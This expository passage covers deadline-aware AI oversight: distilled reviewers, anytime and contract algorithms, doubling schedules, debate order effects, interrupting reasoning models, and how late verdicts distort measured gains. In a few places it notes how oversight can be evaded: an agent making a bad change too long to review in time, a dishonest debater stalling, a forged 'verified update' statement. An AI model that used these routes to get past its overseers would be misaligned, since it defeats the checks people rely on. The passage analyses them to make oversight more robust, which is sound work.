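Distillation need not replace the whole review. A model can learn to answer the lower questions directly while the top of the tree still runs live. For the example review, assuming that a direct answer always takes 10 seconds, the options are:

| What the model answers directly | Delay | Work | Subanswers left to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 64 final pieces | 70 seconds | 1,060 seconds | 84 |
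| The 16 questions above them | 50 seconds | 260 seconds | 20 |
| The four main subquestions | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 4 |
| The whole question | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 0 |

The lower questions are usually better to distill because they recur, which provides plenty of examples to learn from. Reviewers often have to determine whether a function checks a password's expiry date, but they judge the safety of this particular rewrite only once.

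The operator can also distill everything and run the full process again on suspicious actions. If 1% of actions need it, each action takes about 21 seconds of work on average, and the other 99% wait only 10 seconds. The full review covers evidence the distilled model may have ignored and restores the record for the cases investigators are most likely to ask about. Leike and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent defer to a person when it is very uncertain, for instance on inputs unlike its training data.

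But a distilled model can be confidently wrong, and those errors raise no suspicion. To find them, the operator can also send a random sample of cases through the full process. If 300 randomly chosen verdicts all agree with the full process, the operator can be about 95% confident that the two disagree on fewer than 1% of similar cases. These audits would take 88 hours of machine work, but no action has to wait for them. They would miss any mistake that the distilled model and the full process share, and shared mistakes are likely if the same model answers the subquestions.

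Whether distillation saves work overall depends on how many decisions the model serves before it needs replacing. Suppose the operator runs the example review 10,000 times to produce training labels, which takes 2,944 hours of work, and then spends 56 hours on training and testing. The 3,000 hours of preparation are spread over all later decisions:

| Decisions served before retraining | Preparation per decision |
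|---|---|
| 5,000 | 36 minutes |
| 10,300 | 17.5 minutes |
| 100,000 | 1.8 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 10.8 seconds |

A full review takes almost 18 minutes of work, so distillation only saves work after about 10,300 decisions. If the agents under review change so often that the distilled overseer has to be replaced after 5,000, running the full review every time would take less work. Distillation could still be worthwhile for its shorter delay. But the first decisions may have to wait, because the labels alone would take about 46 hours even with 64 workers constantly busy.

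It is reasonable to distill judgments that come up often, on familiar cases, where mistakes do limited harm and someone can correct them. The full review should still run for unfamiliar cases and irreversible actions whenever the deadline allows. For example, deleting a production database is rare and may be permanent. If the deletion can wait an hour, there is no reason to accept a 10-second verdict over a full review that takes 70 seconds.

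## Having an answer ready when time runs out

The full review is the obvious choice for that deletion because the operator knows an hour is available. Often, though, nobody knows the deadline in advance. An intruder may start copying files at any moment, and the operator then needs whatever verdict the review can give, but a review tree that is still running may not have one.

### Anytime algorithms

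Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, studied planning problems in which the time available for a response varies. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Dean and Boddy argue that this is not enough for many planning tasks, which need the best answer that the available time allows. They introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that returns a result whenever it is interrupted, with the result's value depending on how long the procedure has run. Eric Horvitz developed a similar idea, flexible computation, in 1987.

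Suppose a reviewer checks a large company's access rules at random to estimate what share are faulty. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points after 100 rules, 5 after 400, and 2.5 after 1,600. The reviewer can stop at any time and report the current estimate.

A performance profile plots expected quality against time. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, distinguishes three measures of quality: certainty (how likely the result is to be correct), accuracy (how close it is to the exact answer) and specificity (how detailed it is). For example, a reviewer could first report that a change weakens password checks and later name the faulty function, making the review more specific.

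A profile is most useful to an operator if it never falls, so that waiting never makes the answer worse. It also helps if similar cases have similar profiles, because the operator can then predict how much another minute will improve the answer. Many profiles rise quickly and then flatten, as in the sampling example, where halving the error takes four times as many checks. Stopping early then reduces the answer's quality by a smaller proportion than it reduces the time.

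### Why a review tree needs to know its deadline

In 1991 Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein distinguished two kinds of anytime algorithm. An interruptible algorithm, like the sampling above, has an answer whenever someone stops it. A contract algorithm must be given its time limit at the start, and may have nothing useful if someone stops it before that limit.

A review tree of fixed depth is a contract algorithm. With enough machines, the example review has the answers to its 64 smallest subquestions after 40 seconds and to its four main subquestions after 60. By then it has done 1,050 of its 1,060 seconds of work, but it has no verdict until the four main answers are combined at 70 seconds.

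If the operator knows the deadline, this is easy to avoid. With enough machines, a review of depth d takes 20d + 10 seconds, so a 60-second deadline allows depth 2, which finishes after 50 seconds. If the deadline is unknown, the operator has to turn the contract algorithm into an interruptible one.

### The doubling schedule

The standard method is to run the contract algorithm with longer and longer time limits and return the result of the longest completed run. Russell and Zilberstein suggested doubling the limit each time.

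With limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, the runs finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 minutes. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run finishes. Just before the 15th minute, the best available result comes from the 4-minute run, although an operator who had known the deadline could have used all 15 minutes for one run. The machine would have to be 15/4 = 3.75 times as fast to match that single run.

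In general, just before the run of length 2^(k+1) finishes, the elapsed time is 2^(k+2) − 1 and the longest finished run has length 2^k. Dividing the first by the second gives

4 − 1/2^k.

This ratio approaches 4 as the runs get longer. The worst case over all interruption times is called the acceleration ratio, so the doubling schedule's is 4. If the interruption comes late in the schedule, at a random moment between one run's finish and the next, the ratio averages about 3.

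Doubling is the best rate of growth. If each run is c times as long as the one before, the same calculation gives c²/(c − 1), which has its minimum of 4 at c = 2. A factor of 1.5 gives 4.5 because too much time goes to short runs, and a factor of 3 also gives 4.5 because the wait for the next result is too long. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing proved in 1999 that no schedule on one processor can do better than 4, even with irregular run lengths.

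More processors reduce the penalty. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, assign the runs to m processors in rotation and make each run (m + 1)^(1/m) times as long as the previous one. They prove that the resulting acceleration ratio is the lowest possible:

(m + 1)^((m + 1)/m) / m.

| Processors | Acceleration ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
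| 2 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 1.40 |

With two processors, for example, the runs alternate between them, and each run is about 1.73 times as long as the one before. One processor takes runs of 1, 3 and 9 minutes and the other takes runs of about 1.7, 5.2 and 15.6 minutes, so a fairly recent result is always available.

An operator may also have several reviews in progress without knowing which verdict will be needed first. López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel (2014), in *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving*, prove that the best ratio for n problems on m processors is

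(n/m) × ((m + n)/n)^((m + n)/m).

For four reviews on one processor, this is about 12.2. With one processor per review it is 4, the same as for one review on one processor. The comparison is harsh because the ideal operator knows when the interruption will come and which review it will concern.

### The example review with a surprise deadline

These theorems assume that a run can have any length and uses only one processor, but a review tree comes in a few fixed sizes and can use many machines at once. Bernstein and colleagues leave such parallel contracts to future work, but the example review is small enough to work out directly.

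The operator can run reviews of depth 0, 1, 2 and 3 one after another, or start all four at once. The table shows when each verdict arrives, in seconds, under both options and under a single review whose depth the operator chose in advance.

| Depth of verdict | Many machines, one chosen depth | Many machines, depths in turn | Many machines, all at once | One machine, one chosen depth | One machine, depths in turn |
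|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 260 | 330 |
| 3 | 70 | 160 | 70 | 1,060 | 1,390 |

With many machines, running the depths one after another is wasteful. If a surprise deadline comes at 60 seconds, only the depth-1 verdict is ready, whereas an operator who had known the deadline would have had the depth-2 verdict. With a surprise deadline at 80 seconds, the gap is two levels.

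Starting the reviews at all four depths at once removes the gap. Together they take 1,390 seconds of work, 31% more than the deepest one alone, and need 68 machines at the busiest moment instead of 64. The operator has a provisional verdict from 10 seconds onward, and the final verdict arrives no later than if the deepest review ran alone.

On one machine, running the reviews in turn, from shallowest to deepest, works well because each takes more than four times as long as the one before, so the shallow ones add little time. A surprise deadline leaves the operator with a review one level shallower than they could have had only if it falls in one of three short windows, such as between 260 and 330 seconds. With eight machines, the operator has to compromise, because the four reviews together need at least 174 seconds and so can't all finish in the 160 seconds that the depth-3 review needs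 alone.

The deeper reviews can also reuse work from the shallower ones. If all four reviews use the same splits, the model answers the four main subquestions directly for a provisional verdict while it splits them further for the next one. This saves 60 seconds of work. If the depths run in turn, the last verdict arrives after 130 seconds instead of 160. But a bad first split, such as one that omits the question of who can reverse the change, then affects every verdict except the one at depth 0. Separate splits might have revealed the omission.

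### Dividing the time among the parts

So far each step has taken a fixed 10 seconds. If steps can vary in length, the operator also has to divide the time among them. This is harder than choosing the length of a single run, because the output of a combination step depends on the quality of the answers it receives. Zilberstein describes each component by a conditional performance profile, which gives the expected quality of its output for a given input quality and running time.

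He works through a case with two steps in sequence. Their qualities after t seconds are 1 − e^(−λ₁t) and 1 − e^(−λ₂t), where a larger λ means faster improvement, and the quality of the result is the sum of the two. The best division is the one at which another second would add equally to either step. If the total time is t, the first step should get

x = (ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂t) / (λ₁ + λ₂).

Suppose a reviewing model first gathers facts about a proposed change and then looks for flaws. In this invented example, gathering facts improves at a rate of 0.1 per second and looking for flaws at 0.05. With 60 seconds, the model should spend about 25 on facts and 35 on flaws. With 10 seconds, it should spend 8 on facts and 2 on flaws. With less than 7 seconds, the formula would leave no time to look for flaws.

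That last result shows why it matters how the qualities combine, since a review that gathers facts but never looks for flaws is useless. If the verdict needs both steps to succeed, their qualities multiply, and the best split of 10 seconds is about 4.7 seconds for gathering facts and 5.3 for looking for flaws. Using the additive formula instead would give a result only about 60% as good.

Finding the best division for a large system can be extremely hard. Zilberstein reports that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But there is a shortcut that works upward from the bottom, calculating the best profile for each question from the profiles of its immediate parts. It gives the best overall division under three conditions:

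- No two parts of the tree share a subquestion.
- Better inputs never make a step's output worse.
- Each step has a limited number of inputs.

The example review meets the third condition because each combination has four inputs. It meets the first unless the operator caches answers. If two branches both use a stored list of who can open a database, extra time spent on that list improves both, so the operator can no longer plan the branches separately. The second condition seems reasonable but needs testing, since a longer and more accurate answer might make a weak model perform worse at the next step.

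Parallel hardware makes the time easier to divide. If every branch has its own machine, all four can use the same 20 seconds, and the operator only has to divide the time between levels. With one machine, giving more time to one branch leaves less for the others. To use either method, the operator would need profiles for the steps of a real review, and could measure them by giving each step different amounts of time on past cases.

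### When a later verdict is worse

The doubling schedule returns the result of the longest finished run, which is the best one only if quality never falls with more time. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to a measured profile for recursive oversight by people. In its experiments, people answered multiple-choice questions. Others wrote critiques comparing two of these answers and gave their own answer, a third group compared two of those critiques, and so on. The 32 participants all had university degrees, and each set had 64 questions.

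The table shows the results for school mathematics. Each elapsed time is the sum of the average times at each level, assuming that people at the same level work in parallel and nobody waits between levels.

| Source of the answer | Elapsed time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 15 minutes | 66.3% |
| Vote among seven people | 15 minutes | 85.9% |
| Critique of two answers | 29 minutes | 82.5% |
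| Critique of two critiques | 45 minutes | 90.6% |
| One more level | 59 minutes | 93.8% |

The levels form a good profile because each one improves on the last, though by a shrinking amount. The vote does better than the first critique in about half the time, although one slow person among the seven would make it take somewhat longer than 15 minutes. An operator with 20 minutes should therefore collect independent answers, and one with an hour should go deeper. On an English test, voting with seven people was still faster than a single critique but slightly less accurate (57.0% against 58.1%).

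The pattern was less regular when people judged AI outputs on harder questions. A model wrote the answers and the lower critiques, and a person made the final judgment. With the larger of two models, accuracy on mathematics was 68.8% at the first level of critique, 70.3% at the second and 65.6% at the third. On English it was 67.2%, 64.1% and 71.9%. Accuracy dropped from one level to a later one in all four combinations of model and subject. The drops are small, at most three questions out of 64, so chance could explain them. But an operator has no reason, from these data, to assume that the third level is better than the second.

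Wang found that models that call themselves can also get worse with depth. In one run of the simple search task, DeepSeek had to find a "magic number" hidden in a text. At depth 2, it took 260 seconds and answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it presumably remembered from training. Without recursion, it would have answered in about four seconds.

An operator should keep every provisional verdict instead of replacing each with the next. Tests on past cases can show which depth is most reliable for each kind of question. If the depth-1 review found a specific input that lets an outsider in and the depth-2 review approved the change without mentioning it, someone should try that input before trusting the deeper review.

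### Debates cut off in the middle

If a debate runs out of time after one side has spoken and before the other has replied, the judge has heard an unanswered argument. Speaking order can matter even when both sides have had equal time.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. In each debate, two models accused different suspects and spoke three times each. Judges chose the true culprit 63% of the time when the model accusing that suspect spoke first, but 41% when it spoke second.

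The size of this effect is uncertain. The debates covered only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so some of the difference may come from how hard the stories were. The main experiment provides firmer evidence that presentation matters. When one side used a persuasive trick, such as jargon or extra length, judges moved toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right.

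Speaking order may matter most early in a debate, when a short deadline would stop it. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three models with different political roles discussed abortion, climate change and gun violence in every possible speaking order. In the opening statements and first rounds, all three expressed more right-leaning attitudes when the Republican spoke first and more left-leaning ones when the Democrat did. By the concluding remarks, their attitudes tended to be the same whether a neutral or a partisan model had opened. These were the debaters' attitudes, not a judge's verdicts, so the effect on oversight could be different.

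The simplest precaution is to stop only after complete pairs of turns. If the deadline is in 60 seconds, the judge needs 30 and each statement takes 10, there is time for three statements. The judge should hear only two and use the extra 10 seconds to think. When both sides speak at the same time, every turn is already a complete pair.

Equal turns do not guarantee a fair result. In the earlier code review example, the debate was balanced after four statements, but the reviewer had not yet pointed out that the production system ran another version of the library. At each possible stopping point, the operator could ask both sides whether they have another reply that would change the verdict. A short answer takes less than a second to write. If the losing side says yes, the judge should treat the verdict as provisional, although a dishonest debater could always say yes to gain time.

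An operator with spare machines can also run the debate in both orders at once, with a different judge for each. This doubles the work but adds no delay if both judges are available. Agreement between them is only weak reassurance if they are poor judges. The people in Liu and colleagues' experiment were right about 52% of the time, averaged over the two orders, which is hardly better than guessing between the two suspects.

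The number of rounds before a debate settles varies by task. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports a pilot with three models on 50 difficult science questions. Most of the gain in accuracy came between the first and fourth rounds, and later rounds added little. A deadline after the first round would have lost most of the gain in accuracy, but one after the fourth would have lost almost none.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

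At each step in a tree or debate, the model may reason privately at length before it answers. Stopping that reasoning early is another way to meet a deadline. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics and programming problems, mainly with three openly available models, stopping each model after 10% to 90% of its usual reasoning.

When the researchers closed the reasoning section and made the models answer, accuracy mostly rose with the share of reasoning completed, so the models behaved almost like interruptible algorithms. But on hard problems, an early interruption could make the final answer up to ten times as long, because the model kept reasoning inside it. When the researchers demanded code immediately, the models often reasoned in the code's comments. Demanding a mathematical answer in a fixed format shortened the output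 but reduced accuracy.

Time spent writing the answer after an interruption still counts toward the deadline. A verdict that normally takes 12 seconds to write could take two minutes. An operator needs to limit the answer's length and interrupt early enough to leave time for it.

Asking the model to hurry can be worse than stopping it. A request to speed up did little harm on easy problems, but on hard ones some models stopped reasoning almost at once and gave wrong answers, which Wu, Miroyan and colleagues call panic. Accuracy fell by as much as 30%. A prompting method that keeps reasoning short did not prevent panic, and on competition mathematics it raised one model's panic rate from 3.8% to 13.1%.

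New information during a review caused the largest losses, up to 60%. The models often treated corrections as suspect and continued with the original problem. In a live review, a correction might be that someone has just changed the server's permissions. Adding a statement in the model's own voice that it had verified the update fixed this on the easier mathematics problems but only partly on the harder ones. An attacker might add the same statement to a false update, so an operator should consider who could use it.

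### Training models to stop well

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards the answer a model gives after it has finished. A model trained this way has little reason to reach a usable conclusion early. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, reward it at several stopping points instead. During training, their method cuts the reasoning off after 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the model has to summarize its best answer each time in at most 128 tokens. The goal is to maximize

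P₁r₁ + P₂r₂ + P₃r₃ + P₄r₄,

where Pⱼ is the weight given to stopping point j and rⱼ is the expected score of the answer there. With equal weights, a model that finds the right answer after 3,000 tokens and keeps it scores 0.75, while one that finds it after 7,000 scores 0.25. Ordinary training would give both a score of 1.

The model also trains separately on writing summaries from unfinished reasoning. The example review lacks this ability at 60 seconds, when it has four answers and no verdict. At 20 milliseconds per token, the summary would take at most 2.6 seconds.

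On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the method did better than a standard one at every reasoning length tested, up to 8,000 tokens. On a model with 7 billion, the gain was at most about five percentage points. Some of the improvement was unrelated to early stopping. A version that rewarded only the full 8,000 tokens also beat the standard method at every length, because it trained the summary separately and used a less noisy way of estimating which steps helped.

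*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) criticizes the separation because what the model learns from writing summaries cannot improve its reasoning. It proposes changing the token limits as training proceeds. Both projects concern a single model's reasoning, and Qi and colleagues tested theirs only on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. An operator could train a whole review tree in the same way by cutting reviews off at random times and rewarding the combining model for verdicts that match those of the finished review. The operator would also need to reward the model for reporting that the evidence is incomplete, or it might learn to guess.

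### Allowing an "unresolved" verdict

If a review can return only "safe" or "unsafe", its verdict is a guess when it is interrupted. A third verdict, "unresolved", avoids this and triggers the system's fallback action. The review should return "unsafe" if a finished check has found a serious flaw, and "safe" only if every required check has finished without finding one. Otherwise, it should return "unresolved" with a list of the unfinished checks, so that a person or a later review can continue the work.

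With this rule, the operator can learn of a problem early. In the example review, a simple program can block the change after 40 seconds if one of the final answers shows that the new code lets in a former employee. As with stopping at the first failed step, one mistaken answer is then enough to reject a safe change. The operator can therefore make the early block provisional while the review continues to combine answers, which helps to correct mistakes. This delays a safe change by at most 30 seconds.

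The share of unresolved verdicts also shows whether the scheme fits its deadline. If half of all reviews end unresolved, the operator needs a faster review or an earlier start. If the fallback lets unresolved changes through, an agent could get a bad change past the review by making it too long to check in time.

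## Deciding when more review is worth the wait

If a review returns a provisional verdict at each depth, the operator can act on each verdict or wait for the next. Computer scientists use the term metareasoning for reasoning about how long to reason. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out principles that much later work builds on. They treat each piece of thinking as an action and weigh its benefit against the time it takes, so the right amount of thinking depends on the problem. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts a driver, who must rely on quick intuition to avoid a sudden obstacle, with someone choosing a retirement investment, who should think slowly.

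### The value of computation

The benefit of more thinking is a better decision, and its main cost is usually time. The value of computation is the difference between them:

value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the delay.

The operator should continue the review while the expected improvement exceeds the loss from waiting, and stop when it doesn't. Suppose that acting now is worth U. Thinking for another 20 seconds and then acting is worth U, plus the expected improvement, minus the loss from waiting 20 seconds. Both options include U, so the choice depends only on the improvement and the loss.

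In the example review, each extra level takes 20 seconds if there are enough machines. Suppose the first level of splitting adds 100 units of value to the decision, the second adds 60 and the third adds 30.

| Next level | Added value | Net value at 2 units a second | Net value at 4 units a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 to 1 | 100 | +60 | +20 |
| Depth 1 to 2 | 60 | +20 | −20 |
| Depth 2 to 3 | 30 | −10 | −50 |

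The operator should stop at depth 2 if each second of waiting loses 2 units, and at depth 1 if it loses 4. Dividing each level's gain by 20 seconds gives the highest rate of loss at which that level is worthwhile: 5 units a second for the first level, 3 for the second and 1.5 for the third. Above 5 units a second, the operator should act on the immediate answer.

The result also depends on the hardware. On a single machine, the three levels add 50, 200 and 800 seconds. If each second of delay loses 2 units, the first level only breaks even and the other two produce large net losses.

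### Thinking that cannot change the decision

More thinking can make an operator better informed without improving the decision. Suppose approving a software change gains $1,000 if the change is safe and loses $10,000 if it is not, while rejecting it gains nothing. The operator should approve if the probability that the change is safe is above about 91%. The current estimate is 95%, so approving is already the right choice.

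One check would move the probability that the change is safe to either 92% or 98%. The operator would approve the change in both cases, so this check has no value. Another check catches four out of five unsafe changes and never raises a false alarm. It would stop an unsafe change in 4% of cases and save $10,000 each time, or $400 per check on average. If it takes 20 seconds and waiting costs $5 a second, its net value is $300.

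Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper that dates from 1990, applies the same reasoning to programs that play board games. Let α be the value of the move that currently looks best, and let x be the value that another move might turn out to have after further search. The expected benefit of searching that other move is the average of

max(0, x − α).

A search step helps only if it makes another move overtake the current favorite. Russell calls a position irrelevant if no change in its value could alter which move looks best, and his program doesn't search such positions. It repeatedly takes the search step with the highest net value and stops when no step has a positive net value. In preliminary tests on Othello, it won six of eight games against a standard program that looked six moves ahead. It examined about 76,000 positions, compared with 4.6 million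 for the other program.

When a review stops at the first serious flaw, the unfinished checks are also irrelevant, and only a second look at that flaw still has value. The fallback action matters too. If the system rejects a change whenever no verdict arrives, a "reject" verdict leads to the same action as no verdict.

### Looking more than one step ahead

To find the exact value of continuing, an operator would have to consider every later decision about whether to stop. A common shortcut is to compare acting now with acting after one more step. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, prove that this shortcut gives the best stopping point if the comparison takes negligible time and if, once one step is not worthwhile, no later step is. The second condition holds if the gains shrink as quality improves and each second of waiting does at least as much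 harm as the one before. The gains of 100, 60 and 30 shrink, so looking one level ahead works in that example.

If the gains were 100, 10 and 90, the shortcut would stop the review too early. At 2 units lost per second of delay, the second level would reduce the net gain by 30 units, so the operator would stop at depth 1 with a net gain of 60. Continuing to depth 3 would give 80. Debates can follow this pattern, as in the earlier code review example, where the last statement reversed the verdict.

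Progress is usually uncertain as well. Suppose the operator has a depth-1 verdict and waiting costs 2 units a second, or 40 units a level. The second level adds nothing by itself, but one time in four it turns up a lead, such as a suspicious function. Following a lead at the third level adds 280 units. Without a lead, the third level is useless. The operator has three ways to decide:

- Looking one level ahead, the operator sees a cost of 40 and no gain, and stops.
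- Committing to both levels in advance gives an average gain of 70 for a cost of 80, which is not worthwhile either.
- Running the second level and continuing only if there is a lead costs 40, then gives a one-in-four chance of gaining 240. The average net gain is 20.

Hansen and Zilberstein call a plan of the last kind a monitoring policy. It is a table that shows, for each moment and each level of quality reached so far, whether to stop or continue. If U(q, t) is the value of acting at time t on an answer of quality q, the value of being in that position is

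V(q, t) = max(U(q, t), average of V(q′, t + Δt)),

where q′ is the quality after another step of length Δt. The average covers every quality the step might produce, weighted by its probability. The calculation starts at the last possible moment, when the only option is to stop, and works backwards. It takes on the order of m²n operations for m quality levels and n time steps. For ten quality levels and three decisions that is about 300, and the operator can do it before any review begins.

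The same method can show when to abandon a review. *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines* (Hansen and Cohen, 1992) works backwards from the deadline and continues a task only while running it until the next check has a higher expected value than abandoning it. A review that will almost certainly finish late occupies machines and may delay a fallback that could start immediately.

In *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein measured how much value can be lost through shortsighted stopping. Their programs searched for short routes through 50 to 90 cities while a monitor checked progress about every tenth of a second. The table shows how much value each rule lost on average, across the five problem sizes.

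| Stopping rule | Using a performance profile from past cases | Using a forecast from the current run |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 34% to 57% | 14% to 37% |
| Looks at the whole remaining run | 1.8% to 3.7% | 1.1% to 1.6% |

Progress on these problems is irregular. A search often goes several steps without finding a shorter route, and the shortsighted rule tends to stop the search during such a stretch.

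### The cost and errors of the stopping rule

Deciding whether to continue also takes time. Suppose that in the example review, a model needs five seconds before each level to judge whether that level is worthwhile. Stopping at depth 2 then requires three judgments, which take 15 seconds. At 2 units a second, that delay reduces the net gain from 80 to 50. Always stopping at depth 2 would avoid the judgments and keep the full 80. Judging each case separately is useful only if cases differ enough for the judgment to change the depth, and if the model can recognize the difference.

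Perfect stopping rules can also be impractical to compute. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) prove that dividing computing time among anytime algorithms working on different problems is NP-complete, like Zilberstein's problem of dividing time among the parts of one system. A table computed in advance avoids most of the delay during a review. The next level can also start while the model is still evaluating whether to run it, which may waste some work but adds no delay.

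Building the table also takes work. Svegliato and colleagues note that a performance profile often requires more than a thousand solved cases and must be rebuilt if the algorithm or the problem changes. A thousand full runs of the example review would take about 294 hours of machine work, and switching to a new reviewing model would make the profile out of date. Their method needs no profile because it fits a curve to the progress of the current run, but its early forecasts can be too optimistic. It also used ten readings a second, while the example review produces only four verdicts, which are very few points for fitting a curve.

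A deeper problem is that monitoring requires knowing how good the current answer is. Hansen and Zilberstein give the example of a route-planning program, which has the length of its current route but not that of the best one. A route of length 260 is excellent if the shortest possible route is 250, but poor if the shortest is 100. An overseer is in a worse position, because a review that missed a flaw can look exactly like a review of a flawless change.

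A model can be confidently wrong, so its own confidence may mislead an operator deciding whether to add another level of review. In the example review at 2 units a second, an operator who expects the third level to add 60 units when it adds only 30 loses 10 units by continuing. One who expects the second level to add 30 when it would add 60 loses 20 by stopping. Instead of asking the model how confident it is, it may be safer to look at whether the verdict changed between the last two depths, how many checks remain unfinished, or whether independent reviewers disagreed. Operators can use past cases to estimate how often another level reversed the verdict after each of these signs.

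### Language models that decide how long to think

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* applies the value of computation to a model's own reasoning, to decide whether more thinking is worth the extra computation. Many current models already vary how long they reason. In *Late but Valuable*, a November 2026 study of simulated laboratory decisions, Barazandeh and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 5.5 in a fast mode, which answers directly, and a thinking mode, in which the model chooses how much to reason first.

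The decisions were about samples of optical fiber and quantum dots (tiny semiconductor particles). Each sample had one of 42 equally likely hidden states, and the model saw one, three or five noisy measurements. Because the researchers had specified every probability and payoff, they could calculate the best decision exactly and score each answer against it. As described earlier, the payoffs ranged from −1 for accepting a bad sample to 1 for accepting a good one.

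When the score ignored time, fast answers fell short of the best decision by an average of 0.268 over 1,200 decisions, and thinking answers by only 0.057. Most of the fast mode's shortfall was a failure of metareasoning. The model asked to keep measuring or adjusting good samples when it could have worked out from the durations in the prompt that no time was left.

Setting the thinking effort higher brought no detectable improvement, though it increased the time needed for 99% of answers to arrive from 8.6 to 14.2 seconds. For these decisions, an operator who minds delay at all has little reason to choose the higher setting. Barazandeh and colleagues cite *Gaia2*, a 2026 benchmark for AI agents, which found that extra effort can even reduce performance in time-sensitive tasks.

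The next experiment enforced deadlines on 600 new decisions and allowed only "accept" or "reject". Thinking mode led fast mode by 0.123 with a 60-second deadline, but by 0.005 with a 2.1-second deadline, when only about half of thinking mode's answers arrived in time. These deadlines ran from when the program sent its request, whereas in a real laboratory the clock starts when the measurement becomes available. When the researchers timed another 600 decisions that way, preparing and spacing out the requests took a median of 4.6 seconds, and at least 96.5% of answers in both modes missed the 2.1-second deadline. An operator who times only the model can therefore badly overestimate how many verdicts will arrive in time.

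### Why value and arrival time belong together

A simple stopping rule subtracts a penalty for elapsed time from the value of the answer. This works if each second of delay reduces the value by the same amount, whatever the answer is. It fails with a firm deadline, because a late answer loses all its value, so better answers lose more.

Suppose an operator measures two things separately: the share of verdicts that arrive on time, and the average gain of a verdict over the fallback. Multiplying them seems to give the gain the review will deliver. Barazandeh and colleagues show when this goes wrong. Let a be the share of verdicts on time, and let v_on and v_late be the average gains of on-time and late verdicts. The average over all verdicts is a × v_on + (1 − a) × v_late, so

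predicted gain = a × [a × v_on + (1 − a) × v_late].

Only on-time verdicts take effect, so

delivered gain = a × v_on.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the error:

predicted − delivered = a × (1 − a) × (v_late − v_on).

If some answers arrive on time but are unusable, *a* covers only the usable ones, and the whole expression is multiplied by the share of on-time answers that are usable.

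In the paper's example, half the answers arrive on time. On-time answers gain 0.05 and late ones 0.35, for an average of 0.2. Multiplying the on-time share by this average predicts a gain of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, but only on-time answers count, so the delivered gain is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the prediction. The error of 0.075 is the on-time share times the late share times the difference in gain between the two groups (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3). It disappears if late and on-time answers gain the same amount, or if all answers are on time or all are late.

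To find out whether this happens in practice, the researchers collected one fast and one thinking answer to each of 1,200 new decisions, with 60 seconds allowed. They then replayed the recorded arrival times against shorter deadlines and replaced every late answer with a rejection. Since the answers stayed the same, this showed which ones a deadline would discard. The results at 2.1 seconds were:

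| Mode | Answers on time | Average gain, on time | Average gain, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 96% | 0.050 | 0.044 |
| Thinking | 45% | 0.051 | 0.251 |

The late thinking answers were worth about five times as much as the on-time ones. Of the on-time answers, 96% had no recorded thinking. Answers with more than 400 tokens of thinking gained 0.526 on average, but none arrived in time. After grouping similar decisions, the simple multiplication predicted a gain of 0.047 per decision for thinking, about the same as for fast mode. Thinking actually delivered 0.023, less than half of what fast mode delivered.

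The multiplication overstated thinking's advantage over fast mode by 0.0241 (95% confidence interval 0.0165 to 0.0317). A repeat on 300 new decisions gave 0.0191, and late answers were again worth more, by a factor of about three. But the ranking of the two modes did not replicate, since fast mode delivered more in the first run and thinking delivered slightly more in the second, by a margin that chance could explain. The effect may also be specific to some models. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose fast answers were already good, the researchers detected no gain from thinking and no effect of the deadline on that gain.

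The direction of the error depends on the system's fallback when a verdict is late. When the researchers rescored the same answers assuming that the system accepts the sample if an answer is late, the multiplication understated the advantage of thinking at deadlines of four and six seconds. An operator therefore can't correct for the error without knowing the fallback.

### If the hard cases also take longest

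The late answers in the replay may have been more valuable because harder decisions both take longer and leave more room for a good answer to help, so the replay does not show that thinking added the value. A comparison of four models supports part of this explanation. From easy to hard decisions, the median time of Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 2.8 to 7.8 seconds and that of Claude Fable 5.1 from 1.3 to 10.2 seconds, while models that did not think first stayed near one second. On hard decisions, Opus chose the best action 88% of the time, while Haiku and Sonnet without thinking did so at most 28% of the time.

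Recursive oversight could have the same problem, since hard questions presumably need more levels or more rounds. This inference comes from simulated decisions by single models, and nobody has measured the problem in a full review tree or debate.

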